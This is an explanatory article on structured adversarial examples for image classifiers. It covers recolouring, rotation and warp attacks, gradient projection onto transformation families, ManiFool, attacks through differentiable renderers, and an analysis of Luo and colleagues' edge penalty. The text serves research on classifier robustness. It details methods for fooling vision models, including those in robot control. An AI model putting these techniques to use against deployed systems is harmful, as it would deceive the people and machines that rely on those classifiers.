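# Structured adversarial examples: fooling image classifiers with recolouring and geometric warps

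## What is a structured adversarial example?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "garbage truck". An adversarial example is a picture deliberately altered so that the classifier returns a wrong label, although a person still sees the same thing. In the most studied form, the attacker adds faint noise, changing every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A structured adversarial example is instead made with a specific kind of transformation, such as recolouring the original or rotating, shifting or smoothly warping it. The attacker searches the pictures that transformation can produce for the one that most increases the classifier's error.

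In *Data Augmentation via Structured Adversarial Perturbations*, Luo, Mobahi and Bengio (2020) shifted the colours of a picture of a toy cow in a direction calculated to worsen their classifier's prediction. The classifier's confidence in the label "cow" fell from 87.29% to 61.16%.

### Images, losses and gradients

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, usually three per pixel for the strengths of red, green and blue. On a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary image files store these strengths in steps of 1/255. Mathematically, the list is a vector, x, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, holds photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a far larger collection of more detailed photographs, and its usual version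 has 1,000 classes. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) used ImageNet pictures at 299 × 299 pixels, which makes each a list of 268,203 numbers. It attacked ResNet-50, a neural network 50 layers deep that is the common baseline for ImageNet experiments. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a study of how altered images look to people, attacked the same network.

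A classifier assigns an image x a probability for each class and returns the most probable one. Its loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a network with parameters θ classifies x when the correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For the toy cow, it rises from about 0.14 to 0.49. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss over many images, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise it.

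The attacker's main tool is the loss gradient, ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Together these rates give the direction in pixel space in which a small change raises the loss fastest. An attacker with access to the network's parameters can compute the gradient efficiently, by the same procedure that training uses.

### The standard attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack as an optimisation problem. Choose a set of allowed perturbations, then find the one that makes the loss largest. In the standard version the only restriction is on size:

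maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here δ is the list of pixel changes, ε is the norm budget, and ‖δ‖ₚ is an ℓp norm, which measures the total size of the changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) defines it as the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p. With p = 2, this is straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ0 "norm" counts the altered values. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel value can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of its neighbours. Common budgets are about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

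The quickest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, looked only at the sign of each number in the gradient and moved every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel by at most ε. With ε = 0.007, the method changed the label that GoogLeNet, an early ImageNet network, gave to a photograph. The paper explains why such a small change is enough by considering a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. The method shifts that model's output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays fixed.

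Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size. After each repetition, it moves the image to the nearest point in the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel value to within ε of the original. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were similar. They took this as evidence that attacks using only the gradient would rarely do much better, and PGD became a standard test. Their experiments used ℓ∞ budgets, but the formulation works for any allowed set, and they left richer notions of visual similarity for later work.

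### From a budget to a family of transformations

A structured attack has the same objective but a different set of allowed images. Instead of choosing δ freely, the attacker chooses a list of parameters φ, within stated limits, for a transformation T, and the new image is x′ = T(x; φ). In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) compare the two kinds of set. The first contains all images within ε of x. The second contains all rotated and shifted copies of x, with rotations of at most 30 degrees and, in their CIFAR-10 experiments, shifts of at most 3 pixels each way. Choosing an image from the second set means setting three numbers, an angle and two shifts, compared with 3,072 for the first.

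Other families have fewer parameters or many more. Hosseini and Poovendran, in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, recolour a picture with two numbers. They convert each pixel to hue, saturation and brightness, then add one constant to every hue and another to every saturation, leaving brightness unchanged. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes warps by a flow field, which gives each pixel its own small displacement using two numbers. It replaces the norm budget with a penalty on uneven displacement, which makes neighbouring pixels move together. Luo and colleagues find their recolourings and warps by restricting the loss gradient to the changes the family permits.

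### A two-degree rotation

Suppose an ImageNet-sized picture, 299 pixels on a side, shows a dark sea under a bright sky, with a level horizon across the middle. Every colour value is 0.2 in the sea and 0.8 in the sky. Rotating the picture by two degrees about its centre tilts the horizon slightly. Whether or not a viewer notices the tilt, they still see the sea.

The horizon has risen at one side of the picture and sunk at the other by 149.5 × tan 2°, or 5.2 pixels. Two thin wedges, about 780 pixels in total, have switched between sea and sky, and each of their colour values has changed by 0.6. The ℓ∞ distance between the two pictures is therefore 0.6, or 153/255, which is 38 times a budget of 4/255. The ℓ2 distance is also large, at about 29, even though fewer than one pixel in a hundred has changed. Noise that changes every value in the picture by the full 4/255 produces an ℓ2 distance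 of only 8.1. These figures leave out the corners, where the rotation uncovers empty space and increases the distance further. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains more generally that pixel values jump at the outlines of objects, so even a one-pixel shift of the whole image produces a very large ℓ2 distance.

If the attacker instead adds noise of 4/255 to the level picture, the flat sky becomes faintly speckled, which can't happen through rotation. So neither allowed set contains the other, although both include the unaltered picture and rotations so small that they hardly change a pixel. To check one half of this on real photographs, Rowe and colleagues compared every image in the CIFAR-10 test set with a scaled, rotated and shifted copy of itself. No pair fell within the usual ℓp budgets.

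Engstrom and colleagues accept that two images close in an ℓp norm look alike, but reject the claim that images that look alike must be close in that norm. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, doubts the first claim too, because a change that is small in the norm can remove an edge or a corner that a viewer relies on. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, however, an attacker can reduce the contrast between two pixels by at most 16/255, so any bold outline survives. Borji's objection is stronger for ℓ2 and ℓ0 limits, which let the attacker concentrate the whole change on a few pixels.

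### Norm-bounded, structured, unrestricted

A structured attack is limited in the kinds of change it can make to an image, while a norm-bounded attack is limited in the size of the change. The standard attack is only norm-bounded, so it can change each pixel independently within its budget. An attack can also be both structured and norm-bounded. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, analyse colour changes that must be small recolourings of an image and also stay under an ℓp limit. In their comparison, ordinary ℓp attacks put most of their energy into fine detail, while a recolouring attack shifted the image's colours broadly and consistently.

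Researchers use "unrestricted" in several senses. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, mean any realistic image to which people would give one label and the classifier gives another. This includes norm-bounded attack images and ordinary photographs that the classifier happens to get wrong. Song and colleagues used a generative model to create new pictures from scratch, and they compare the threat to a stop sign manufactured to deceive, rather than an existing sign with stickers added. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) drops the realism requirement and allows any picture whose class people can recognise. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest on similar terms. An attacker could submit any picture, including one made by pixel noise,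 rotation or trial and error, and would win if human judges agreed unanimously that it showed a bird (or a bicycle) and the classifier confidently gave the other answer.

More recent papers often use "unrestricted" in a narrower sense. In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), an unrestricted attack changes attributes such as colour, rotation or style, whereas older attacks add small noise. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) drops the distance limit but requires the result to stay faithful to the meaning of the original image. In this narrower sense, "unrestricted" refers only to the missing limit on pixel distance, so it applies to many structured attacks even though they are tightly restricted in other ways. A face drawn from scratch by a generative model is unrestricted in Song's sense but not structured, because it is not a transformation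 of any particular original.

### A definition in three conditions

Fazlija and colleagues complained of this lack of precision and wrote a formal definition. It starts from an original image that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. The attacker applies a transformation that no ℓp limit on pixels defines. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

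1. People still give it the same label: the class they most often choose for the altered image is the one they most often choose for the original.
2. The classifier is wrong: it returns some other class.
3. The alteration goes unnoticed: when people rate how modified images look, the average ratings of altered and original images differ by no more than a set tolerance. Fazlija and colleagues use 0.2 on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

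Fooling the model meets only the second condition. An attack's success rate, the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies, doesn't measure whether those images meet the first or the third. Fazlija and colleagues showed the results of six published attacks to human raters, and all six attacks failed the third condition. Rotation attacks may also fail it. Engstrom and colleagues filled the uncovered corners of their rotated images with black, and Hosseini and Poovendran objected that such borders may look unnatural, even though nobody would mistake the object. The toy cow fails the second condition. At 61.16% confidence, "cow" must still be the classifier's first choice, so recolouring raised the loss without causing an error.

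The definition requires the classifier to have labelled the original image correctly, so mistakes it was already making don't count as successful attacks. Including them would raise the success rate. The third condition compares averages over many images, so it is a test of the attack as a whole more than of any single image.

Not everyone requires the third condition. Fazlija and colleagues attribute an informal version of it to earlier benchmarks, including Brown's contest, but the contest rules require only that the judges agree on the class. Borji argues that requiring an attack to be imperceptible makes little sense for systems that process millions of images with nobody watching. The core requirements for a structured adversarial example are membership in the family and the first two conditions. Only experiments with people can settle the separate question of whether they also take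 the picture for an untouched one.

### Why study the restriction

Structured adversarial examples are of interest partly because they are realistic. Engstrom and colleagues call pixel noise contrived and unlikely to occur outside an attack, whereas a tilted camera or an off-centre object produces a rotation or shift without an attacker. However, a structured attack searches for the worst transformation in its family, which may be rare even if other transformations in that family occur naturally.

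A second motive for structured adversarial examples is training. Engineers routinely add altered copies of images to a training set, which is called data augmentation. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that augmentation normally uses changes likely to occur in the test images, such as shifts, while adversarial noise produces inputs that hardly ever occur naturally. Luo and colleagues wanted to combine the advantages of both. They conjecture that training on raw noise uses up part of a network's capacity on changes that may never appear in natural pictures. Random sampling works for a transformation with two or three parameters, but a warp has thousands, so random draws cover almost none of the possibilities. Following the loss gradient leads directly to a difficult case, and restricting the change to a family of transformations keeps that case plausible.

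Structured attacks also test whether a classifier is invariant to a transformation, meaning that its label for an image stays the same after the transformation. Hosseini and Poovendran start from shape bias, a finding in psychology that people name objects by their shape more than by their colour or texture. A classifier with the same bias would label a blue frog as a frog. Searching over hues tests this, and a single hue that changes the label shows that the classifier is not invariant to hue, at least for that image. Unrestricted pixel noise cannot isolate a property in this way because it alters colour, texture and fine detail at once.

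The test is fair only if the change is label-preserving, meaning that people would still give the picture the same class. A half turn makes a 6 into a 9, and a new colour can make one species of bird look like another. Experimenters therefore limit the size of each change. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of roughly a tenth of the image's width.

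## How is the loss gradient restricted to a transformation family?

The loss gradient specifies a separate change to each pixel value, and a rotation, recolouring or warp can rarely make all of those changes at once. A structured attack has to find the change in its family that best matches them. Attackers do this by differentiating the loss with respect to the transformation's parameters, by projecting the gradient onto the changes the family can make, or by penalising implausible changes. The resulting images can differ considerably because each method measures the size of a change differently.

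### The gradient in parameter space

T(x; φ) is the altered image, and φ is the list of parameters, such as an angle and two shifts. As one parameter increases, each pixel value changes at some rate. The Jacobian, J, is the table of these rates, with one column for each parameter. A small parameter change u changes the image by about Ju. All changes of this form make up the tangent space, the flat approximation to the family at the current image. It is a line when there is one parameter and usually a plane when there are two.

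Let g stand for the loss gradient at the current image. A small pixel change v raises the loss by about gᵀv, the sum of the products of matching entries. If v has to equal Ju, the increase is gᵀJu, which is the same as (Jᵀg)ᵀu. The gradient with respect to the parameters is therefore

Jᵀg

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the transformation parameters φ is Jᵀg, where g is the loss gradient with respect to the pixels and J is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to φ. Each entry of Jᵀg measures how well the effect of one parameter lines up with g. The attacker repeatedly updates the parameters by φ ← φ + ηJᵀg, where η is a step size, and produces a new picture from the new φ.

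The method is simple, but its result depends on the units. If the attacker measures the angle in degrees instead of radians, the angle's entry in Jᵀg becomes 57.3 times smaller, because a degree changes the picture 57.3 times less than a radian does. That smaller number is also in degrees, so the same formula turns the picture about 3,300 times less than before, while the shifts stay the same. Attackers usually correct for this by hand. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) attacked computer-drawn objects in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*. One of their methods used a step of 0.15 for an object's pose and 0.002 for the points on its surface. They settled on such values after three people had inspected the resulting images.

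### Projection onto the tangent space

Measuring a step by how far it moves the picture, rather than the parameters, removes the problem with units. The attacker looks for the tangent change Ja that lies closest to g, which means making ‖g − Ja‖² as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives Jᵀ(g − Ja) = 0, so whatever is left of the gradient must be perpendicular to every column of J. If no column is a combination of the others, the solution is a = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg, and the corresponding change to the picture is

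Pg = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg

Pg is the orthogonal projection of g onto the tangent space. Among all tangent steps of a given ℓ2 length, the one along Pg raises the loss fastest. Rescaling the parameters changes J but not the tangent space, so Pg is the same whether angles are in degrees or radians.

The correction comes from the matrix JᵀJ, which measures how much each parameter changes the image and how much the parameters' effects overlap. In geometry this is called a pull-back, because it carries a measure of distance between images back to the space of parameters. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses the same construction to measure the distance between inputs to an image generator by how much the features of the generated images differ.

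The parameter gradient and the projection move the picture in the same direction when the columns of J are perpendicular and equally long. With a single parameter, the direction is always the same, though the step length can differ.

### Pricing changes instead of forbidding them

Projection does little for very large families. A flow field can move every pixel on its own, and in a grey picture with some variation everywhere, such movements can imitate almost any small pattern of noise. The tangent space then contains nearly everything, and projecting onto it removes nearly nothing. A penalty can still favour warps in which neighbouring pixels move together. The task becomes to choose the change v that maximises

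gᵀv − ½vᵀRv

The first term is the rise in the loss. The second is the price, set by a symmetric matrix R that might, for instance, charge for differences between neighbours. The derivative is zero when g = Rv, so the answer is

v = R⁻¹g

Every change must cost something, or the attacker could raise the loss without limit in this approximation.

Multiplying the gradient g by R⁻¹ smooths it. Any g is a sum of eigenvectors of R, and R⁻¹ divides each component by its eigenvalue, which measures how heavily R penalises that pattern. Broad patterns have low penalties and survive more or less intact, while fine patterns have high penalties and shrink. None of them disappears, whereas a projection keeps the part of g inside the tangent space and deletes the part perpendicular to it. Repeating the smoothing makes the result smoother still, while repeating a projection has no further effect.

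The literature often blurs the distinction between projections and penalties. Luo and colleagues describe their method as projecting the gradient onto a subspace, but their formulas for recolouring and warping come from penalties and use an inverse matrix in place of a projection. For the toy cow, they took a shortcut and kept only the two strongest patterns of that inverse, which does confine the change to a plane.

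Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, connect an image's pixels in a graph, with strong links between neighbours of similar colour. They penalise differences across strong links, so the perturbation is smooth across a clear sky but can change abruptly at the edge of a roof. At every step they multiply the gradient by the inverse of the corresponding matrix, which they liken to projected gradient descent. But because the matrix is invertible, every perturbation remains possible in principle, though rougher ones incur a larger penalty. *SmoothFool* (2019) instead applies a blurring filter to the gradient direction, regardless of the image's content. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) suppresses the parts of a perturbation that lead away from natural images, with adjustable strength, while keeping the original norm limit.

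One formula covers all of these constructions. Put the price on the parameters rather than the pixels, and the attacker maximises (Jᵀg)ᵀu − ½uᵀSu, which gives

u = S⁻¹Jᵀg

This is the parameter gradient if S is the identity matrix, the projection written in terms of the parameters if S is JᵀJ, and Luo's warp if S penalizes uneven displacement. When the parameters are the pixels themselves, J is the identity and S is R.

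### Three pixels

Suppose an image has three grey pixels in a row and loss gradient g = (3, −1, 1). An unrestricted attacker would brighten the first and third pixels and darken the middle one. If the only permitted transformation is a uniform change in brightness, T(x; φ) = x + φ(1, 1, 1), the Jacobian J is a single column of ones, so Jᵀg = 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 and JᵀJ = 3. Projecting g onto this column gives (3/3) × (1, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 1). The attacker therefore brightens all three pixels, because brightening the outer two raises the loss more than brightening the middle one lowers it.

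The gradient has length √11, or 3.32, and its projection has length √3, or 1.73. A step of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.332 along the gradient and 0.173 in uniform brightness. The restricted attacker therefore gets √3/√11, or about 52%, of the unrestricted increase.

A penalty allows something in between. Charge for the size of the change, plus γ times the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The gradient splits into patterns that this penalty prices separately:

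(3, −1, 1) = (1, 1, 1) + (1, 0, −1) + (1, −2, 1)

The three patterns have penalty weights 1, 1 + γ and 1 + 3γ. With γ = 1, the second pattern shrinks to a half and the zigzag to a quarter, which gives (1.75, 0.5, 0.75). The middle pixel now brightens, though less than its neighbours, and a step in this direction keeps 84% of the unrestricted gain. With γ = 0 the result is the raw gradient, and with γ = 100 it is roughly (1.01, 0.99, 0.99), nearly the projection. In general, a penalty turns into a projection when all tangent directions have the same weight and the weight on every direction perpendicular to them grows without limit.

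### What the cosine measures

The 52% is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the tangent space. A short step raises the loss by the length of the gradient times the length of the step times the cosine of the angle between them. The unrestricted attacker steps along the gradient, where the cosine is 1. The restricted attacker does best by stepping along Pg, where the cosine is ‖Pg‖/‖g‖. This is 0.52 for the brightness attacker, who must therefore take a step 1.9 times as long to raise the loss by the same amount.

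Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, arrived at the same measure while studying attacks on a model whose gradient they couldn't see. They define a good guess at the gradient as a unit vector whose inner product with the true gradient is as large as possible. In one test, they replaced the gradient with its average within each square tile, which is an exact projection onto patterns that are constant within each tile. The three-pixel example is a single tile. Building this structure into an ℓ∞-bounded attack reduced its failure rate from 11.6% to 4.6%.

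They also found that a poor direction is often good enough. They took one step with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, using the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. Such a step achieves on average a fifth of the full first-order gain. It still left an ImageNet classifier wrong on more than 60% of 1,000 random images, though the classifier may have got some of them wrong before the step. A low cosine with the gradient is therefore weak protection when the budget is large. The budget here was about three times the usual one for ImageNet.

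The figure also depends on the norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the free attacker in the three-pixel example gains 5ε and the brightness attacker gains 3ε, or 60% as much. The model matters as well. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* cites a theoretical result that a classifier trained to be more robust to unnatural changes than to natural ones has gradients lying roughly along the natural ones. Restricting an attack to natural changes should then weaken it less, although a single family such as rotation covers only a few of them. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) uses the reciprocal, ‖g‖/‖Pg‖ (1.9 for the three pixels), during training to measure how far a network's gradients stray from directions estimated from the data.

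The cosine describes only the first small step. Zhang and colleagues compared their smoothed attack with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard search for the smallest pixel change that fools a network. The smoothed attack succeeded as often with smaller changes. A perfect unrestricted search would have found changes at least as small, since it could also use any smooth perturbation, so smoothing must have helped the search find better answers.

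### Why one step is not enough

Brightness is easy because adding a constant to every pixel moves the image in a straight line through pixel space, at least until a value reaches black or white. Rotations, shifts and warps move it along curves. If the horizon in the level picture of the sea moves up by five pixels, five rows change from the sky's 0.8 to the sea's 0.2. The tangent at the starting position changes only the row at the boundary, which darkens by 0.6 for each pixel of movement. Extended to five pixels, the tangent no longer gives a shifted picture, because it lowers that row by 3.0, to an impossible −2.2, and leaves the next four rows as sky.

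An attacker can avoid this by changing φ and then applying the transformation afresh, because every picture then comes from T itself. To respect limits such as 30 degrees, the attacker clips φ after each step, just as ordinary PGD clips pixel values. Luo and colleagues similarly use one gradient to calculate a displacement for each pixel, then warp the picture by those displacements instead of adding the linear change to its pixel values.

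Even within the family, the gradient and the Jacobian change after a sizeable move, so the best direction at the start may no longer raise the loss. Iterative attacks recompute both after each step. Luo and colleagues took only one step because they wanted images for training and thought iterative methods would take too much computation for that.

### ManiFool, step by step

The clearest example of the full procedure is ManiFool, which Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, designed to find the smallest geometric transformation that changes a classifier's label. It works with families whose members can be combined and undone, such as rotations, shifts, changes of scale and the changes of perspective produced by a moving camera. For a classifier with two classes, let f be a score that is positive as long as the label is the original one. ManiFool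 then repeats five steps:

1. Compute ∇f, the gradient of the score at the current picture.
2. Project its negative onto the tangent space, in parameter form: u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f.
3. Rescale u to the step length that lowers f most, and add a fraction of the previous step. This momentum term makes the search less likely to get stuck.
4. Turn u into an actual transformation, and apply it to the current picture.
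5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, start again from the new picture.

ManiFool returns the combination of all the small transformations. Step 4 is a retraction, a rule that brings the attack back to the transformation family. Each parameter has a matrix, its generator, that describes an infinitesimal rotation, shift or stretch. ManiFool adds up the generators in the proportions given by u and takes the matrix exponential of the sum. For a pure rotation, the exponential gives the rotation exactly. Moving each point along the tangent to its circle instead would also enlarge the picture, by 13% for a turn of 30 degrees.

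With more than two classes, ManiFool runs this search once for each of the most probable alternative labels, with f as the original label's score minus the alternative's, and keeps the smallest transformation. Kanbak and colleagues measure a transformation's size by the distance the picture travels through pixel space as it passes through intermediate transformations, divided by the ℓ2 norm of the original picture. In practice, they cut the direct path into short pieces and add up their lengths. A network's invariance score is the average of this size over many images, so a higher score means that it takes larger transformations to change the network's label. They count any change of label as a success, even if the original label was wrong.

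*Structured adversarial examples* checks its method against Manitest, an earlier algorithm that works outwards over a grid of parameter values until the label changes. Manitest finds the smallest fooling transformation on the grid, but the grid it must search grows rapidly with the number of parameters. The test used 1,000 images of handwritten digits and a small network.

| Allowed transformations | Parameters | ManiFool: size | Manitest: size | ManiFool: time | Manitest: time |
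|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 2 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Shifts and rotations | 3 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Shifts and scaling | 3 | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| Shifts, rotations and scaling | 4 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

ManiFool's transformations were between 1% and 9% larger than the ones Manitest found. It was barely faster for shifts alone, but between five and ten times as fast for transformations with three or four parameters. Any error makes the network look more invariant than it is, because the search has missed a smaller transformation.

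The speed allowed Kanbak and colleagues to test full-sized ImageNet networks on 5,000 images each. Within a single design, deeper networks tolerated larger transformations. This didn't always hold across designs, since the 18-layer ResNet was less invariant than the 16-layer VGG. The ranking also changed somewhat when they used random transformations instead of the worst ones they could find, so the two tests aren't interchangeable.

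They then trained an 18-layer ResNet further on CIFAR-10 images that ManiFool had transformed. After one extra pass through the data, its score rose from 1.13 to 1.78. A pass with random transformations of typical ManiFool size raised it to 1.55, and one with the plain training images left it at 1.10. The gradient contributed the difference between 1.78 and 1.55. Training on ManiFool's images reduced accuracy on ordinary test images by 0.6%.

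### Gradients through a renderer

The family need not consist of operations on a finished photograph. A renderer is a program that draws a picture from a description of a three-dimensional scene: the objects, their surfaces, the lights and the camera. If the renderer is differentiable, meaning that it also supplies the rate at which each pixel changes with each item in the description, then T is the renderer and φ is the scene. The attack is the parameter gradient again. In the version with the sign function, each step is

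φ ← φ + α · sign(Jᵀg)

with J now the Jacobian of the renderer and α the step size. Jain and colleagues print this formula with the correct class's raw score in place of the loss. With that choice the plus sign has to become a minus, or the attack would help the classifier.

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, built a renderer with exact formulas for its derivatives. They described the lighting with 147 coefficients that can express only gradual variation, which rules out the speckled illumination that free pixel noise would correspond to. Changing only the lighting made a 101-layer ResNet classify a t-shirt as a miniskirt. An attack usually needed fewer than ten steps and took a few seconds. To change an object's shape, they applied the chain rule again, from the pixels to the tilt of each small triangle on the object's surface, then to the triangle's corners.

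Liu and colleagues set the norm budget on the scene's parameters instead of the pixels, allowing a change of at most 0.1 in each lighting coefficient, or 0.002 in the position of a surface point along each axis. Within these limits, calculated changes fooled the network more often than random ones. By adding up the gradients from several cameras, they also found a single lighting set-up that fooled the classifier from several angles. When they limited the light to natural skies with only three parameters, they could still find adversarial examples, but with more difficulty.

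Renderers are hard to differentiate partly because objects hide one another. As an edge moves across a pixel, the pixel switches abruptly from one surface to another, and the derivative doesn't exist there. Liu and colleagues ignored these switches, which is reasonable for tiny changes of shape but not for rotating an object. They left attacks on pose to later work.

Most realistic simulators are still not differentiable. *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) gets round this by connecting a photorealistic simulator to differentiable rendering. *Tex3D* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, leaves the physics simulator unchanged and adds a second, differentiable renderer. At each moment, this renderer draws the target object with the same pose, camera and light as the simulator. The attacker uses it to compute the gradient, adjusts the object's surface pattern and copies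 the pattern back into the simulator. The accuracy of the gradient is limited by how closely the two renderers match.

### When search replaces gradients

If there are few enough parameters, an attacker can search a grid of their values instead of using the gradient. At ten values each, three parameters give 1,000 pictures, which a classifier can process quickly. Six parameters give a million, and a grid over the 147 lighting coefficients is infeasible. Random sampling at least lets the attacker choose how many pictures to try.

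Finite differences are a middle option between searching over the parameters and calculating the gradient directly. The attacker changes one parameter slightly, measures how much the loss changes, and repeats this for the others. Ilyas and colleagues note that estimating the gradient for every value of a 299 × 299 picture this way takes 268,204 evaluations of the loss. For an angle and two shifts, it takes four. Restricting the attack to a family with few parameters therefore helps an attacker who has no access to the model's gradients, though it also reduces what each step can achieve.

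In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) compared random search, finite differences and the gradients of a differentiable renderer. Each method searched over six parameters, the position and orientation of a 3D object, for a pose that made Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, return a particular wrong label. They used 30 objects, such as school buses and fire trucks, and started every search from the best of 300 random poses. The median success rates across objects and labels were 78% for random search, 92% for finite differences and 32% for the differentiable renderer. The last figure isn't strictly comparable, because the differentiable renderer drew the objects and lighting slightly differently from the ordinary renderer used for the other two methods. Even so, Alcorn and colleagues found its gradients noisy. It also used a smooth approximation of the abrupt changes at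 edges, and was several orders of magnitude slower than the ordinary renderer.

Gradient ascent can also stop at a local maximum of the loss, far from the worst pose, since Alcorn and colleagues found that a small rotation could take an object from correctly labelled to mislabelled and back. Engstrom and colleagues used a grid search for rotations and shifts for the same reason. When any wrong label is acceptable, random search is hard to improve on, because Inception-v3 correctly labelled only about 3% of random poses of a typical object.

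Jain and colleagues got similar results. Their VGG-16 network classified 98.6% of unattacked pictures correctly. Five steps of their gradient attacks on pose and shape reduced this to between 48.5% and 65.7%, depending on the method. As a baseline, they tried five poses per picture, spaced evenly over a range of 43 degrees either way, and kept the most damaging one. This reduced accuracy to 27.4%, even though it didn't change the objects' shapes. Jain and colleagues call such sampling inefficient because it takes five trials, but their gradient attacks also took five steps, each of which also required computing a gradient. When they cut the range to 17 degrees, the same sampling left accuracy at 75.7%, so most of its effect came from large turns.

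## How can colours be changed adversarially while edges stay in place?

Recolouring leaves every pixel in place, so it avoids the shifted outlines that make rotations and warps awkward. But the edges between neighbouring areas must stay visible for the picture to show the same object, because people identify objects mainly by shape. Some attackers penalise changes in contrast between neighbouring pixels. Others hold brightness fixed, or give all pixels of one colour the same new colour. Most of the success rates below date from 2018 to 2020 and apply to networks of that period.

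### Luo's edge penalty

Luo and colleagues begin with a measure of how sharply the picture changes at each pixel, which they call edginess. Subtract a pixel's red, green and blue values from those of the pixel to its right, and again from those of the pixel below. This gives six differences, d₁ to d₆, and edginess is the length of that list:

e = √(d₁² + … + d₆²)

It is zero in a flat area and large at an outline.

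Now change the colours of a picture with N pixels by v, a list of 3N numbers. Each difference dᵢ changes at some rate dᵢ′, which depends linearly on v. By the chain rule, edginess changes at the rate

e′ = (d₁d₁′ + … + d₆d₆′) / e

There is one such equation for each pixel. Stacked together, they form a matrix K with N rows and 3N columns, and Kv lists the change in edginess at every pixel. The attacker wants to raise the loss without altering edginess much, and so maximises

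gᵀv − ½λ‖Kv‖²

where g is the loss gradient and λ sets the price. This is the penalty method of the previous section with R = λKᵀK. Luo and colleagues write M for the 3N × 3N matrix KᵀK. Setting the derivative to zero gives Mv = g/λ, and so their solution is

v = M⁻¹g/λ

They also wanted to protect flat areas more strongly by dividing the change in edginess by edginess itself. This would put e² in the denominator of each equation, but the matrix they print has only e, so it doesn't include the extra protection.

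M depends on the picture but not on the classifier, so an attacker could in principle compute the inverse of M once per picture and reuse it against any model. But for a picture of 299 × 299 pixels, the inverse would hold about 72 billion numbers, or 288 gigabytes at four bytes each. Luo and colleagues therefore keep only a few of the inverse's leading eigenvectors, which are the patterns that M penalises least.

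### The missing inverse

M has no inverse. The condition Kv = 0 consists of N equations in 3N unknowns, so at least 2N independent colour changes satisfy it, and the penalty under M is zero for all of them. In a CIFAR-10 picture, they span at least 2,048 of the 3,072 dimensions. Luo and colleagues add a small constant to e to avoid dividing by zero, but that doesn't change the count.

Some of the changes that preserve the lengths of colour differences between pixels are suitable recolourings. Adding the same amount of red everywhere leaves all the differences unchanged. Rotating all the colours slightly about the grey axis, which shifts every hue together, changes the direction of each difference but not its length. But uniform shifts and rotations account for at most six dimensions of the possible changes.

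Many of the other colour changes can be noise. For example, suppose a light grey pixel, with all three values at 0.8, is beside a dark grey one at 0.2. Adding 0.1 to the light pixel's red and subtracting 0.1 from its green turns it pink. The differences between the two pixels go from (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.5, 0.6), and their length rises from 1.039 to 1.049, less than 1%. To first order it doesn't rise at all, because the gain in red cancels the loss in green. In an entirely grey picture, the attacker can tint every pixel separately, one pink and the next green, and the penalty stays at zero. This produces coloured speckle in smooth areas as well as at outlines, so the penalty alone doesn't keep flat areas flat, as it was meant to.

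The optimisation breaks down for the same reason. If any part of the gradient lies among the free changes, the attacker can follow that part indefinitely, and in the linear approximation the loss rises without limit.

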